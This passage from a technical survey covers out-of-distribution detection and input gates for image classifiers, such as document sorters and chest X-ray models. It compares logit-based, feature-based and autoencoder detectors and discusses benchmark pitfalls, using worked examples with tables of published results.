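The 2022 and 2023 studies gave their document classifiers only documents. Gu and colleagues used photographs in a separate experiment on models that locate text, tables and figures on a page, but these were pictures printed in business documents such as annual reports. Later work also stays close to documents. According to Larson and Leach, Sheikh and colleagues collected about 38,000 web images in 2025, including certificates, menus and other types outside the classifier's domain. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026) separates engineering drawings from text documents with 93% accuracy, but both are expected in an engineering archive.

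These experiments therefore mainly measure near-OOD failures, such as a residence permit labelled as a passport. They don't show how often a classifier would accept an image of a toy. ViT's result on receipts suggests that a toy might be easier to detect than an unlisted document, but receipts and toys differ from the training pages in different ways.

In the audit, Amazon's text recognition program found no words on 15,979 RVL-CDIP pages, and about 13,600 of them (85%) were file folders. A classifier that uses only text receives the same empty input from these pages as from a photograph of a toy with no writing on it. If its scores match the proportions among these pages, it should label the toy a file folder with roughly 85% confidence.

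Larson and Leach also tested nearly blank pages by accident, because they painted over the identification code on folder covers, and on many covers the code was one of the few printed marks. Jev recognised 314 folder pages only when the code was visible. Without the code, it labelled 144 of them as scientific publications and 66 as handwritten documents.

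## Experiments on detectors built from the classifier itself

The softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour scores in the document experiments all came from networks already trained to classify documents. These detectors need no second model and usually no retraining. However, the same score can be nearly perfect in one experiment and worse than guessing in another.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max pₖ, the "softmax score" of the earlier experiments. The maximum logit skips softmax and takes the highest logit, max zₖ. The energy score combines all the logits:

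S(x) = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)].

Strictly, energy is the negative of this quantity, but reversing the sign makes a higher value mean a more familiar input, as with the other two scores. The toy and carpet examples from the discussion of softmax theory show how the three scores differ.

| Score | Toy (logits 4, 1, 0) | Carpet (logits −6, −9, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.6% | 93.6% |
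| Maximum logit | 4 | −6 |
| Energy score | 4.07 | −5.93 |

No threshold on the softmax score can separate the two pictures. A threshold of zero on either the maximum logit or the energy score rejects the carpet and accepts the toy. The energy score equals the maximum logit minus log pₖ for the top class, so with three classes these two scores differ by at most log 3, or 1.10. They therefore tend to rank inputs in much the same order, and their results in experiments are often almost identical.

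Whether either score catches the toy depends on the scores of the bank's real documents. If passports usually have a top logit of about 9, a threshold of 6 rejects the toy and keeps most passports. If many passports also have a top logit of 4, any threshold that rejects the toy will reject those passports too.

### Scores from the features

Other detectors use the network's internal features, φ(x), usually the several hundred or few thousand numbers in the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score measures how far these features are from the average for each class, taking into account how much valid inputs normally vary. The developer computes it in three steps:

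1. Run the training examples through the network and average the features of each class c to get its centre, μ_c.
2. Measure how the features vary and vary together around their class centres, pooling all the classes into one covariance matrix, Σ.
3. For a new input, compute the distance to every class and keep the smallest:

d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Suppose there are only two independent features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the passport centre along the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. An input 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, because real documents vary much less in that direction.

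This method assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. If scanned and photographed passports form two separate clusters, their average lies between them, where there may be no passports. The nearest-neighbour score avoids these assumptions by keeping the features of individual training examples. It usually scales each list of features to length 1, then takes the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example. A k above 1 is safer, because with k = 1 a single toy photograph included in the training data by mistake would make similar toys look familiar.

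Scaling the features to unit length turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8), so the score does not depend on how strongly the network responded, much as softmax does not depend on the overall level of the logits. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of this information with a second score. The method records the highest and lowest values that enter each activation layer, computes a Mahalanobis distance from them, and adds the logarithms of the two scores. On 500 test images from document collections, the nearest-neighbour score alone made 79 errors and the combined score made 39. AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.985.

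Keeping training features also has practical drawbacks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, found that some detectors, including nearest neighbour, can take orders of magnitude longer to run than a simple softmax score. It also warns that stored features are open to privacy attacks, which would be a serious concern for a bank if the features came from its customers' passports.

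### Training on unwanted inputs

Developers who can retrain the classifier have another option, which is to show it examples of what it should not accept. Researchers call this outlier exposure. For a softmax classifier, the usual target for an unwanted input is an equal probability for every class, and the training loss becomes

L = L_valid + λ L_out, with L_out = −(1/n)(log p₁ + … + log pₙ).

The constant λ sets how much the unwanted examples count. The toy's probabilities give an L_out of 2.40. The lowest possible value with three classes is 1.10, which occurs when each class gets 33.3%, so training pushes the toy's probabilities toward 33.3% each. With a reject class, training instead pushes the probability of that class toward 100%.

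A classifier with separate sigmoid outputs can be trained on unwanted inputs with a target of zero for every class. The loss on such an input is the sum of log(1 + exp(zₖ)) over the classes, which is 6.02 for the toy and 0.003 for the carpet. Training lowers all the toy's logits until they resemble the carpet's. The unwanted inputs also provide examples that are negative for every class, which ordinary one-against-the-rest training lacks.

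The benefit depends on which examples the developer chooses. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang, Yang and colleagues took outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that don't appear in any of the tests. For a 200-class version of ImageNet, they used the other 800 classes. The table compares results from the ordinary softmax score with those after outlier exposure.

| Valid classes | Near-OOD AUROC | Wrong-type AUROC | Accuracy on valid images |
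|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 → 0.948 | 0.907 → 0.960 | 95.1% → 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 → 0.883 | 0.778 → 0.814 | 77.3% → 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 → 0.848 | 0.901 → 0.890 | 86.4% → 85.8% |

Accuracy fell by about half a point each time. The large near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 came partly from a test set that resembles the outliers used in training, and on ImageNet-200 wrong-type detection got slightly worse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when the foreign inputs met in use resemble those outliers. Accuracy can also fall much further: UDG, another method in the comparison that trains on outliers, cut it to 68.1% on ImageNet-200.

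Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, doubt that a "none" class would work for realistic images. Like Warden, they think the images it would have to cover are too varied to sample well, and they add that the network may need to be much larger to learn them. Researchers are still studying how to label outliers. *AOE* (2026), for example, recalibrates their labels instead of giving them all the same target.

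### A knee in a lung classifier

The objection is weaker when a developer can predict roughly what will arrive by mistake. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *A knee cannot have lung disease*. Hospital staff label X-rays by hand and can mix up the labels when a patient has had several parts of the body X-rayed. A knee X-ray may then reach a classifier built to find lung disease. If the classifier reports a collapsed lung, the knee X-ray moves up the radiologist's list and a patient with a real emergency waits longer.

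Wollek and colleagues trained CheXNet, a widely used chest X-ray network, on 78,468 images from a public collection. CheXNet has a separate sigmoid output for each of 14 conditions, because a patient can have several at once. They added a fifteenth output, "no finding", because low scores on all 14 could otherwise mean either a healthy chest or an X-ray of another body part, such as a knee.

The foreign images came from three public X-ray collections, each of which supplied 3,860 test images. IRMA covers many parts of the body, but its chest X-rays were removed. MURA shows arms, hands and shoulders, and Bone Age shows children's hands.

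Their own method, in-distribution voting, trains the network on some foreign images with an all-zero target. After training, each of the 15 outputs has its own threshold, and the system accepts an image if at least one output exceeds its threshold and otherwise rejects it. Suppose the bank's sorter used the same rule with a threshold of 60% for every class. The toy's sigmoid outputs are 98%, 73% and 50%, so two would exceed the threshold and the sorter would accept the toy. If training on toys lowered the outputs to 5%, 3% and 2%, none would exceed it and the sorter would reject the toy.

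The rule suits classifiers that can assign several labels to an image, since one output above its threshold is enough to accept it. But each added class also gives an image from outside the domain another chance to be accepted. If each of 15 outputs independently exceeded its threshold for 1% of knee images, the system would accept about 14% of them.

The table gives the AUROC for telling chest X-rays from each foreign collection. All three versions of voting used 3,088 foreign training images.

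| Detector | IRMA | MURA | Bone Age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Self-supervised training | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.439 | 0.476 |
| Maximum logit | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.726 |
| Energy | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.724 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Voting, trained with ImageNet photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.913 |
| Voting, trained with IRMA X-rays | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
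| Voting, trained with both | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

CheXNet alone has no way to reject an image, so it scores 0.5 in the first row, as any system that accepts everything would. The maximum logit scores 0.726, which shows that CheXNet's logits contain some information about foreign images, but not much. Self-supervised training, in which the network also learns to predict the rotation and shift applied to each image, did slightly worse than guessing.

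Photographs of everyday objects were more useful as outliers than a narrow set of real X-rays, even though CheXNet would not receive such photographs from a radiology department. When the team trained the detector on all the available Bone Age images, it was perfect on hands but reached only 0.71 on IRMA's mixture of body parts.

The 0.999 partly reflects familiar kinds of image, because IRMA's range of body parts probably includes most of what the other two collections show. The 0.913 from photographs alone is a fairer guide to performance on foreign inputs that nobody thought to collect. The Mahalanobis score was higher than 0.913 without using any foreign examples.

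Adding 3,088 foreign images had no clear effect on CheXNet's main task. Its average AUROC across the 15 outputs was 0.830 without them and between 0.824 and 0.833 with them, depending on their source. With 217,818 ImageNet photographs, nearly three times the number of chest X-rays, AUROC for foreign images rose to between 0.97 and 1.00, but the average for the main task fell to 0.802. AUROC for hernias fell the most, from 0.913 to 0.821. A few thousand varied examples therefore seem a better starting point than as many as possible.

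Every valid test image came from the same collection as the training images. The study therefore doesn't show whether the detectors would also reject chest X-rays from another hospital, the medical equivalent of new-source documents.

### Why the rankings differ from standard benchmarks

The last two columns come from *OpenOOD v1.5*, for a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. A developer who relied on the best-known benchmark to pick a detector would have chosen poorly for the knee.

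| Score | Knee study | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, wrong-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.726 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.724 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

Wollek and colleagues attribute their result to "label overfitting". CheXNet was trained only to distinguish between chest images, so its outputs describe any image as if it were a chest, while its internal features still reflect what kind of image it is. This explains why detectors using the features beat those using the outputs on knee images, but not why they did worse on ImageNet.

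In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 22 existing detectors and their own new one on everyday, medical and industrial images. One of the networks classified 12 varieties of wheat. On foreign inputs ranging from other foods to ordinary photographs, the maximum logit and energy scores both averaged an AUROC of 0.261, while Mahalanobis averaged 0.986. An AUROC of 0.261 means that when a foreign image is paired with a wheat image, the score rates the foreign one as more familiar about three times out of four.

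The wheat varieties look so similar that the network probably has weak logits even for genuine wheat, which leaves little room for a foreign object to score lower. The grains also occupy a small region of feature space because they look alike, so almost anything else lies outside it. Chest X-rays also closely resemble one another, and the diseases are hard to tell apart. ImageNet classes are easier to separate, but they are so varied that a single shared covariance matrix probably describes them poorly. A document sorter falls between these cases. The nearest-neighbour score performed best in every comparison by Gu and colleagues, which suggests that a bank should try feature-based detectors first.

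Training also affects how well a detector works, even when the network's design stays the same. Krumpl and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, the design used for ImageNet in the table above, but with different trained weights. The Mahalanobis score now averaged 0.898 on ImageNet, and energy only 0.417. Their average includes a third group of foreign images, but this can't explain the whole increase for Mahalanobis, because even a perfect score on that group would have raised the older average only to 0.766. On CIFAR-10, where both studies used the same trained networks, both reported a near-OOD figure of 0.842 for Mahalanobis. The new weights are therefore the most likely cause of the change on ImageNet, and a bank that retrains its sorter should test its detector again.

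### How benchmarks have misled

Most tests of ImageNet detectors take their foreign images from other public collections, on the assumption that these contain none of ImageNet's thousand classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the most common test sets and found many that contained one of those classes.

| Test set | Images containing a valid class |
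|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps are between labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others are accidental, such as a picture of a fruit bat with oranges in the background, when "orange" is a valid class. A strong network labelled the picture "orange" with high confidence, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker network missed the oranges and gave a wrong label with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a correct rejection.

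Even a perfect detector would appear to make errors on a contaminated test set. If it were set to accept 95% of valid images, it would also accept 95% of those hidden in Species, giving an apparent false acceptance rate of 54%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, measured errors fell sharply, and they fell further for the Mahalanobis score than for softmax. Contamination had therefore inflated the error rates and hidden differences between detectors. SSB-hard and Textures are still part of OpenOOD's ImageNet tests.

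A bank could easily make the same mistake. If its folder of "non-documents" includes photographs of desks with invoices on them, the test will penalise the sorter for finding the invoices.

**Simple images that strong detectors accept.** To replace the contaminated sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by eye. They also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, which they call unit tests. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the softmax score accepted none. With a vision transformer first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, Mahalanobis also accepted none, and it was the best detector in the study on NINCO's photographs.

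Mahalanobis and two related feature-based scores each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. An average over natural photographs does not show these failures at all, and the detector that does best on photographs of objects may accept every blank page. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed unit tests separately.

**Tuning on the foreign inputs in the test.** A detector usually has one or more settings to choose, such as its threshold. If researchers choose these settings using the same kind of foreign images they later test on, the test will overstate how well the detector works. Shafaei and colleagues measured this effect by using three collections of images instead of two: one of valid images, one of foreign images for choosing the settings, and another of foreign images for the test. They repeated this for 308 combinations of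 collections.

The effect was largest for a network trained directly to separate valid from foreign images. It was almost perfect on the foreign collection it had learned from, but averaged 68% on a new one, where guessing would give 50%. Methods with fewer settings lost less because they could adapt less to one collection. The best of these was ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before reading the softmax score. It still averaged below 80%.

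OpenOOD now uses separate foreign classes for training, tuning and testing. Its first version did not always do this, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that the settings in several well-known papers were chosen using the test images. The problem persists. Krumpl and colleagues include a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers and uses foreign examples to weight the layers. It averaged 0.984 on medical images and 0.544 on ImageNet.

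**Trained classes relabelled as foreign.** Researchers sometimes create a near-OOD test by relabelling one of the known classes as foreign. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) points out that if they do this after training, the data from which the detector learned what is normal still contains examples of that class, and the score partly measures this leak. To test how its sorter treats residence permits as a foreign class, a bank must first remove them from the training data and retrain.

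### Results in 2026

Recent detectors catch wrong-type inputs much better than near-OOD ones, at least on the standard tests. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector based on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The detector compares each image with the names of the valid classes and with a list of other, "negative" texts. The table shows how many foreign images it accepts when it accepts 95% of valid ones.

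| Valid classes | Near-OOD test | AUROC | Accepted | Wrong-type test | AUROC | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO | 0.842 | 60.9% | Textures | 0.967 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.842 | 60.1% | Handwritten digits | 1.000 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.918 | 37.3% | Handwritten digits | 1.000 | 0.00% |

Some of the textures it accepted probably should have been accepted, because many of those images contain a valid object. NINCO's images do not, so accepting any of them is an error. Its hardest classes include doughnuts, which the best detector of 2023 took for bagels 84% of the time, and the Galápagos fur seal, which it took for a sea lion and accepted 98% of the time. A network with a class for fur seals recognised 92% of the same fur seal pictures. The detector had no indication that the difference between fur seals and sea lions mattered, as with Li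 and colleagues' dogs among cats.

The results for the five basic scores are less reassuring on wrong-type inputs. Krumpl and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on three groups of foreign images. The near group shows other everyday objects. The far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The extreme group contains microscope images of tissue and pictures from a food-sorting machine. The far and extreme groups count as wrong-type inputs.

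| Score | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.874 | 0.910 | 0.839 |
| Energy | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.839 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.904 |

For the three scores based on outputs, the images least like the valid ones were the hardest to detect. At a threshold that accepted 95% of valid images, the softmax score also accepted 61% of the pictures from the sorting machine, which show single objects such as nuts, grains and pieces of glass on a plain blue background. The Mahalanobis score accepted 29%. A toy is therefore not necessarily easier to detect than a residence permit, even though it is less like a passport.

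The sorting-machine pictures come from *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images from the same team. They photographed 444 kinds of object one kind at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, so contamination should be rare. After testing 22 detectors on the benchmark, they concluded that detecting even far and extreme inputs remains an unsolved problem.

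Their own detector, PRISM, tries to solve this by using early layers of the network as well as late ones. Late layers keep mainly what separates the known classes, while early layers still respond to colour, texture and background, which often reveal that an input is the wrong type. PRISM joins the features from several layers into one list and finds the 512 directions in which valid inputs vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the input outside them. It needs no foreign examples and adds less than 1% to the running time when it processes images in batches of 16 or more.

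The table averages all the near, far and extreme tests in each field, so it shows how stable a score is across fields but not how well the score performs on any one kind of input.

| Score | Everyday images | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Maximum logit | 0.795 | 0.548 | 0.673 |
| Energy | 0.701 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.953 |
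| Nearest neighbour | 0.860 | 0.755 | 0.925 |
| PRISM | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

PRISM's lead is large, though its designers also ran the comparison and built the industrial benchmark. PRISM is weakest where a foreign input closely resembles a valid one. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD test for ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.688 and it accepted 83% of the foreign images. Even a perfect detector would accept about 40%, because some of those images belong to valid classes. A variant of the Mahalanobis score that also uses the distance to the training data as a whole had a higher AUROC, 0.755, but still accepted 71%.

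In all these tests, the valid inputs resembled the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also ran a version of the ImageNet test whose valid images included blurred and otherwise degraded photographs, drawings and other renderings of the known classes, and newly collected pictures. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points because they tended to treat the altered images as foreign. For the bank, those images correspond to passports from a new scanner.

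## Experiments on filters placed before the classifier

An OOD detector depends on what the classifier has learned, but an input gate is usually a separate model, so its developers can build it to answer one coarse question, such as whether the input is a document. Most published experiments with gates use medical images. One gate rejected 99.6% of everyday photographs but also 15% of valid images. Rejecting that many valid images would be a serious problem for a bank that rarely receives anything other than documents.

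### A layered gate for the document sorter

The bank can check each upload in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. File and metadata checks confirm that the file opens, has a permitted format and size, and contains a plausible number of pages.
2. A type check decides whether the picture shows a document.
3. A quality check looks for blur, glare, low resolution and missing corners.
4. The classifier chooses between passport, invoice and bank statement.
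5. The fallback handles whatever an earlier stage turned away. For a blurred passport it asks for a sharper picture, for a toy it asks for a document, and it sends borderline cases to a member of staff.

The first stage lets the toy through because a photograph of a toy is a valid image file. Metadata can help with some collections. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* suggested using stored camera information to remove drawings and other non-photographs from its origami results. That test would not help the bank, which accepts both photographs and scans. *Detecting Non-CXR Inputs via Validation-Calibrated Thresholds in a Three-Level Convolutional Autoencoder* (Salgado-Rivera, Zamora-Zamora and colleagues, 2026) adds that metadata rules are unreliable when files come from old systems or have missing or inconsistent tags.

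A quality check can have more than two outcomes. *SkinAgent AI* (2026) describes a skincare assistant that checks a photo's resolution, brightness, contrast, and blur, and the number and position of faces. The assistant accepts photos that pass, gives more cautious advice for photos with a warning, and asks for another photo when one fails. The paper gives no error rates for the check, so it doesn't show that the design works. The order of the stages also matters. If the bank checked quality before type, a customer who sent a blurred picture of a toy would be asked for a sharper picture and might send another one of the toy.

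The type check can have more than one stage. *Knowledge-guided multi-task learning with cascade out-of-distribution rejection for rice leaf disease diagnosis* describes a system that first counts plant-coloured pixels and rejects any picture in which they make up less than 35%. This stops pictures of dogs and cats on soil or concrete, but lets through those of animals surrounded by foliage. A second check for these pictures uses attributes that the network predicts, such as shape. A document filter that counted white pixels would similarly let through a photo of a toy on a sheet of paper.

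Every stage adds false rejections. Suppose the three checks before the classifier wrongly reject 0.5%, 2% and 3% of the valid documents that reach them. The classifier then receives 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.97 of the valid documents, or 94.6%, and the checks reject the other 5.4%.

False acceptances are easier to budget by kind of input. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, show that the share of all inputs that a two-stage gate wrongly accepts is at most

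P(B)ε_B + P(U)ε_U,

where P(B) and P(U) are the shares of inputs that are blank and unrelated, and ε_B and ε_U are the rates at which the check responsible for each kind misses it. If 300 of 100,000 uploads are blank and the blank check misses 1% of them, at most 3 get through. If another 100 show objects and the type check misses 10%, at most 10 get through. The bank would gain more from a better type check, even though blank pages are more common.

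Developers can build the type check in at least four ways:

- An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild documents, and the gate rejects images that it rebuilds badly.
- A one-class model learns what documents look like and rejects anything too far from them.
- A two-class model learns from examples of both documents and non-documents.
- A general vision-language model, which takes both images and text, compares the image with a description or answers a question about it.

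### Autoencoder "watchdogs"

An autoencoder gate compresses an image x into a short code, rebuilds an image x̂ from the code, and measures the difference. The usual measure is the mean squared error over the N pixel values,

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

Bui and Marks (2020), in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, call an autoencoder in this position a "watchdog". They trained one on 50,000 handwritten digits. Its average error in rebuilding an image, on a scale from 0 to 28, was 2.4 for digits and 7.9 for pictures of clothing. They treat a large error as proof that an image is foreign, but warn that a small error doesn't prove it valid, because some foreign images may also be easy to rebuild.

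In the traffic-sign system of Bui and colleagues, an autoencoder rebuilds each image, and the image passes if its similarity to the rebuilt version is at least 0.85. Four sample signs scored between 0.89 and 0.97. Three of four sample everyday photographs scored between 0.75 and 0.83, but the fourth scored 0.86, enough to pass. The system therefore has a second layer, a two-class model that the team trained using a generator of out-of-domain images the autoencoder would narrowly accept.

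*Cascade Watchdog* (2021) reports on the same arrangement for digits. The autoencoder caught 9,347 of 10,000 clothing images, and the remaining 653 went to the two-class model. The images that both layers missed had angles, ovals and strokes like those of digits. Two layers can fail on the same picture for the same reason, so a developer can't estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the layers' separate miss rates.

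Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that an autoencoder can rebuild a point with little error even when the point is far from the training data. In their simplest example, every training point has two equal coordinates, such as (0.2, 0.2) or (0.9, 0.9). An autoencoder can store each point as a single number and rebuild it perfectly, and it can do the same for (100, 100), which is far from all the training points. It would rebuild the much closer point (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), a mean squared error of 0.25. In their experiments, non-linear autoencoders also rebuilt some points with little error, both far outside the training data and in the gaps between its clusters.

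### Chester and X-rays from another hospital

In *Chester*, Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019) describe a free chest X-ray tool that runs in a web browser and refuses images that its autoencoder can't reconstruct well. They reasoned that they could not measure the disease classifier's accuracy on images outside its domain, so the tool should not process them. Valid images can also have large reconstruction errors.

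The autoencoder's training set was 106,381 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The foreign test images were bone X-rays, handwritten digits and everyday photographs from CIFAR. Another test set contained 5,232 chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, which are the right type of image but come from a different source and age group. With squared pixel error as the measure, the children's X-rays looked about as foreign as the photographs. Structural similarity, which compares patterns of light and dark, separated the two.

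Cohen and colleagues don't explain the confusion, but the two formulas suggest a reason. Leaving out two small constants, structural similarity is

[2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of a patch before and after rebuilding, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, and σₓᵧ is the covariance. The table applies both measures to an invented patch of four pixels with values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6.

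| Rebuilt patch | Pixel values | MSE | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too bright | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Plain grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |

Pixel error penalizes a change in brightness as heavily as the complete loss of the pattern. An X-ray from another hospital may differ in exposure or contrast but still show ribs and lungs in the usual places. If the autoencoder reconstructs it with the brightness of its training images, the difference adds to the error at every pixel.

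The filter still tended to classify the children's X-rays as outliers. To find out whether this was a mistake, the team made the filter's threshold progressively stricter and ran the disease classifier on the X-rays that passed. Stricter thresholds left fewer images, but the classifier did better on them. The filter's score therefore gave some indication of which images the classifier would work on.

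Whether the higher accuracy is worth the lost coverage depends on who handles the rejected images. Suppose a loose threshold accepts 100 images and the classifier is right about 80, while a strict one accepts 50 and the classifier is right about 45. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the classifier gives 35 fewer correct answers, and a radiologist has to read the 50 rejected images without its help.

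The CIFAR photographs were the hardest of the foreign sets to reject, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the photographs' variety. A plain autoencoder with structural similarity caught foreign images best overall, but the team chose a version trained to produce realistic chest X-rays because the differences between the original and rebuilt images then show users which parts look wrong. The autoencoder and classifier together took about 1.3 seconds to run in the browser.

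### A chest X-ray gate in numbers

Salgado-Rivera and colleagues built a small autoencoder gate for websites that diagnose chest X-rays. It has 25,731 parameters and took about 65 minutes to train on an ordinary desktop processor. The network compresses the 150,528 values of a colour image into 6,272 numbers, then rebuilds the image from them.

The team trained it on 78,484 chest X-rays and measured its mean squared error on another 28,030. They set the threshold at 0.000960, the 95th percentile of those errors, so the gate should reject 5% of valid images. The square root of the threshold is 0.031, so an image passes if its root-mean-square difference from its rebuilt version is no more than about 3% of the brightness range.

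| Test images | Number | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (valid) | 5,606 | 4,743 | 84.6% |
| Everyday photographs | 5,606 | 24 | 0.4% |
| Breast ultrasound scans | 780 | 14 | 1.8% |
| Brain scans | 5,606 | 363 | 6.5% |
| Baggage X-rays | 5,606 | 1,911 | 34.1% |
| Dental X-rays | 517 | 0 | 0% |

The paper describes a sample of 5,606 dental X-rays, but its counts add up to only 517. With no failures in 517 tests, the 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate is about 0.6%.

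The gate rejected 863 valid images, or 15.4%, about three times the intended 5%. Chance can't explain the difference. At a true rate of 5%, the expected number is 280, with a standard deviation of about 16 if the images are independent. The test images must have differed from the validation images in some way that affected the error, perhaps because of how the team split or prepared the collection. The team also used the validation images to decide when to stop training, which would make the errors on them slightly too low, but that effect seems too small to triple the rejection rate. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

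A threshold can come much closer to its target. Han, Choi and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for three gates to keep at least 95% of the valid images in a calibration set, as reported in *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging*. On a separate test set from the same collections, the gates kept 93.8%, 94.5% and 96.3% of the valid images. The bank should still check its false rejection rate on recent uploads, since neither study tested valid images from a new source at these thresholds.

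### Why the gate accepted baggage

Salgado-Rivera and colleagues attribute the baggage result to the images differing from chest X-rays in appearance and structure. This explanation contradicts the gate's principle that the less an image resembles a chest X-ray, the worse the autoencoder should rebuild it. Everyday photographs also look nothing like chest X-rays, and the gate rejected nearly all of them.

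A more likely explanation is that smooth images are easy to rebuild whatever they show. *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) calls this "complexity bias". Its experiments used images of two kinds of particle jet, one simpler than the other. An autoencoder trained on the simpler kind rebuilt that kind more accurately. Training on the more complex kind improved the results for complex jets, but the network still rebuilt simple ones better. Similarly, Nalisnick and colleagues' generative models assigned high probability to blank images.

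The gate averages its error over the whole image, which would make this worse. Suppose an autoencoder kept only the average brightness of each small block of pixels. It would rebuild a plain block perfectly, but a block of alternating 0.4 and 0.6 pixels would have an MSE of 0.01, about ten times the threshold. If such blocks filled only 9% of an otherwise plain image, the image's MSE would be 0.0009 and it would pass. Baggage scans usually have a plain background around the bag. For the bank, the equivalents are a blank page and a small toy in the middle of a white sheet.

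The other results fit this explanation fairly well. Brain scans, which usually have a wide black border, had the second-highest acceptance rate among the foreign images. Ultrasound scans are full of speckle, and few of them passed. The gate accepted no dental X-rays, which suggests that baggage scans did not pass simply because they are X-rays.

This remains an inference, because the paper reports neither the individual errors nor any measure of smoothness. Blurring the everyday photographs in steps and running them through the gate again could test the inference. Blur removes detail without making a street look like a chest, so a higher acceptance rate at each step would support the smoothness explanation.

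Another possibility is that the network learned to copy any input. Bouman and Heskes review this idea and the counter-argument that a small enough code prevents it. This explanation and the earlier one could both be true here, since a network that copies coarsely would copy smooth images best.

### When invalid uploads are rare

Salgado-Rivera and colleagues summarise their results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid images accepted and the share of foreign images rejected. It is 0.92 when the foreign images are everyday photographs. Balanced accuracy gives valid and foreign images equal weight, but almost all of the bank's uploads are valid.

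If a share q of uploads is invalid, and the gate rejects a share d of invalid uploads and a share f of valid ones, the share of its rejections that are correct is

qd / [qd + (1 − q)f].

In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 uploads are invalid. The table assumes that the gate catches all 100.

| False rejection rate | Valid uploads rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% (measured) | 15,379 | 0.6% |
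| 5% (intended) | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |

At the measured rate, fewer than 1% of rejections would be correct, even with perfect detection. If the gate missed invalid uploads as often as it missed baggage scans, 0.4% of rejections would be correct.

Such a gate would lose the bank money at the costs used in the discussion of Chow's rule, €2 for a refusal and €20 for a misfiled document. Catching all 100 invalid uploads would save €2,000, but refusing them would cost €200 and refusing 15,379 valid documents would cost another €30,758. The bank would break even at a false rejection rate of about 0.9%. The gate could still be worthwhile if a rejection cost almost nothing and a wrong acceptance cost a great deal.

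### One-class and two-class gates

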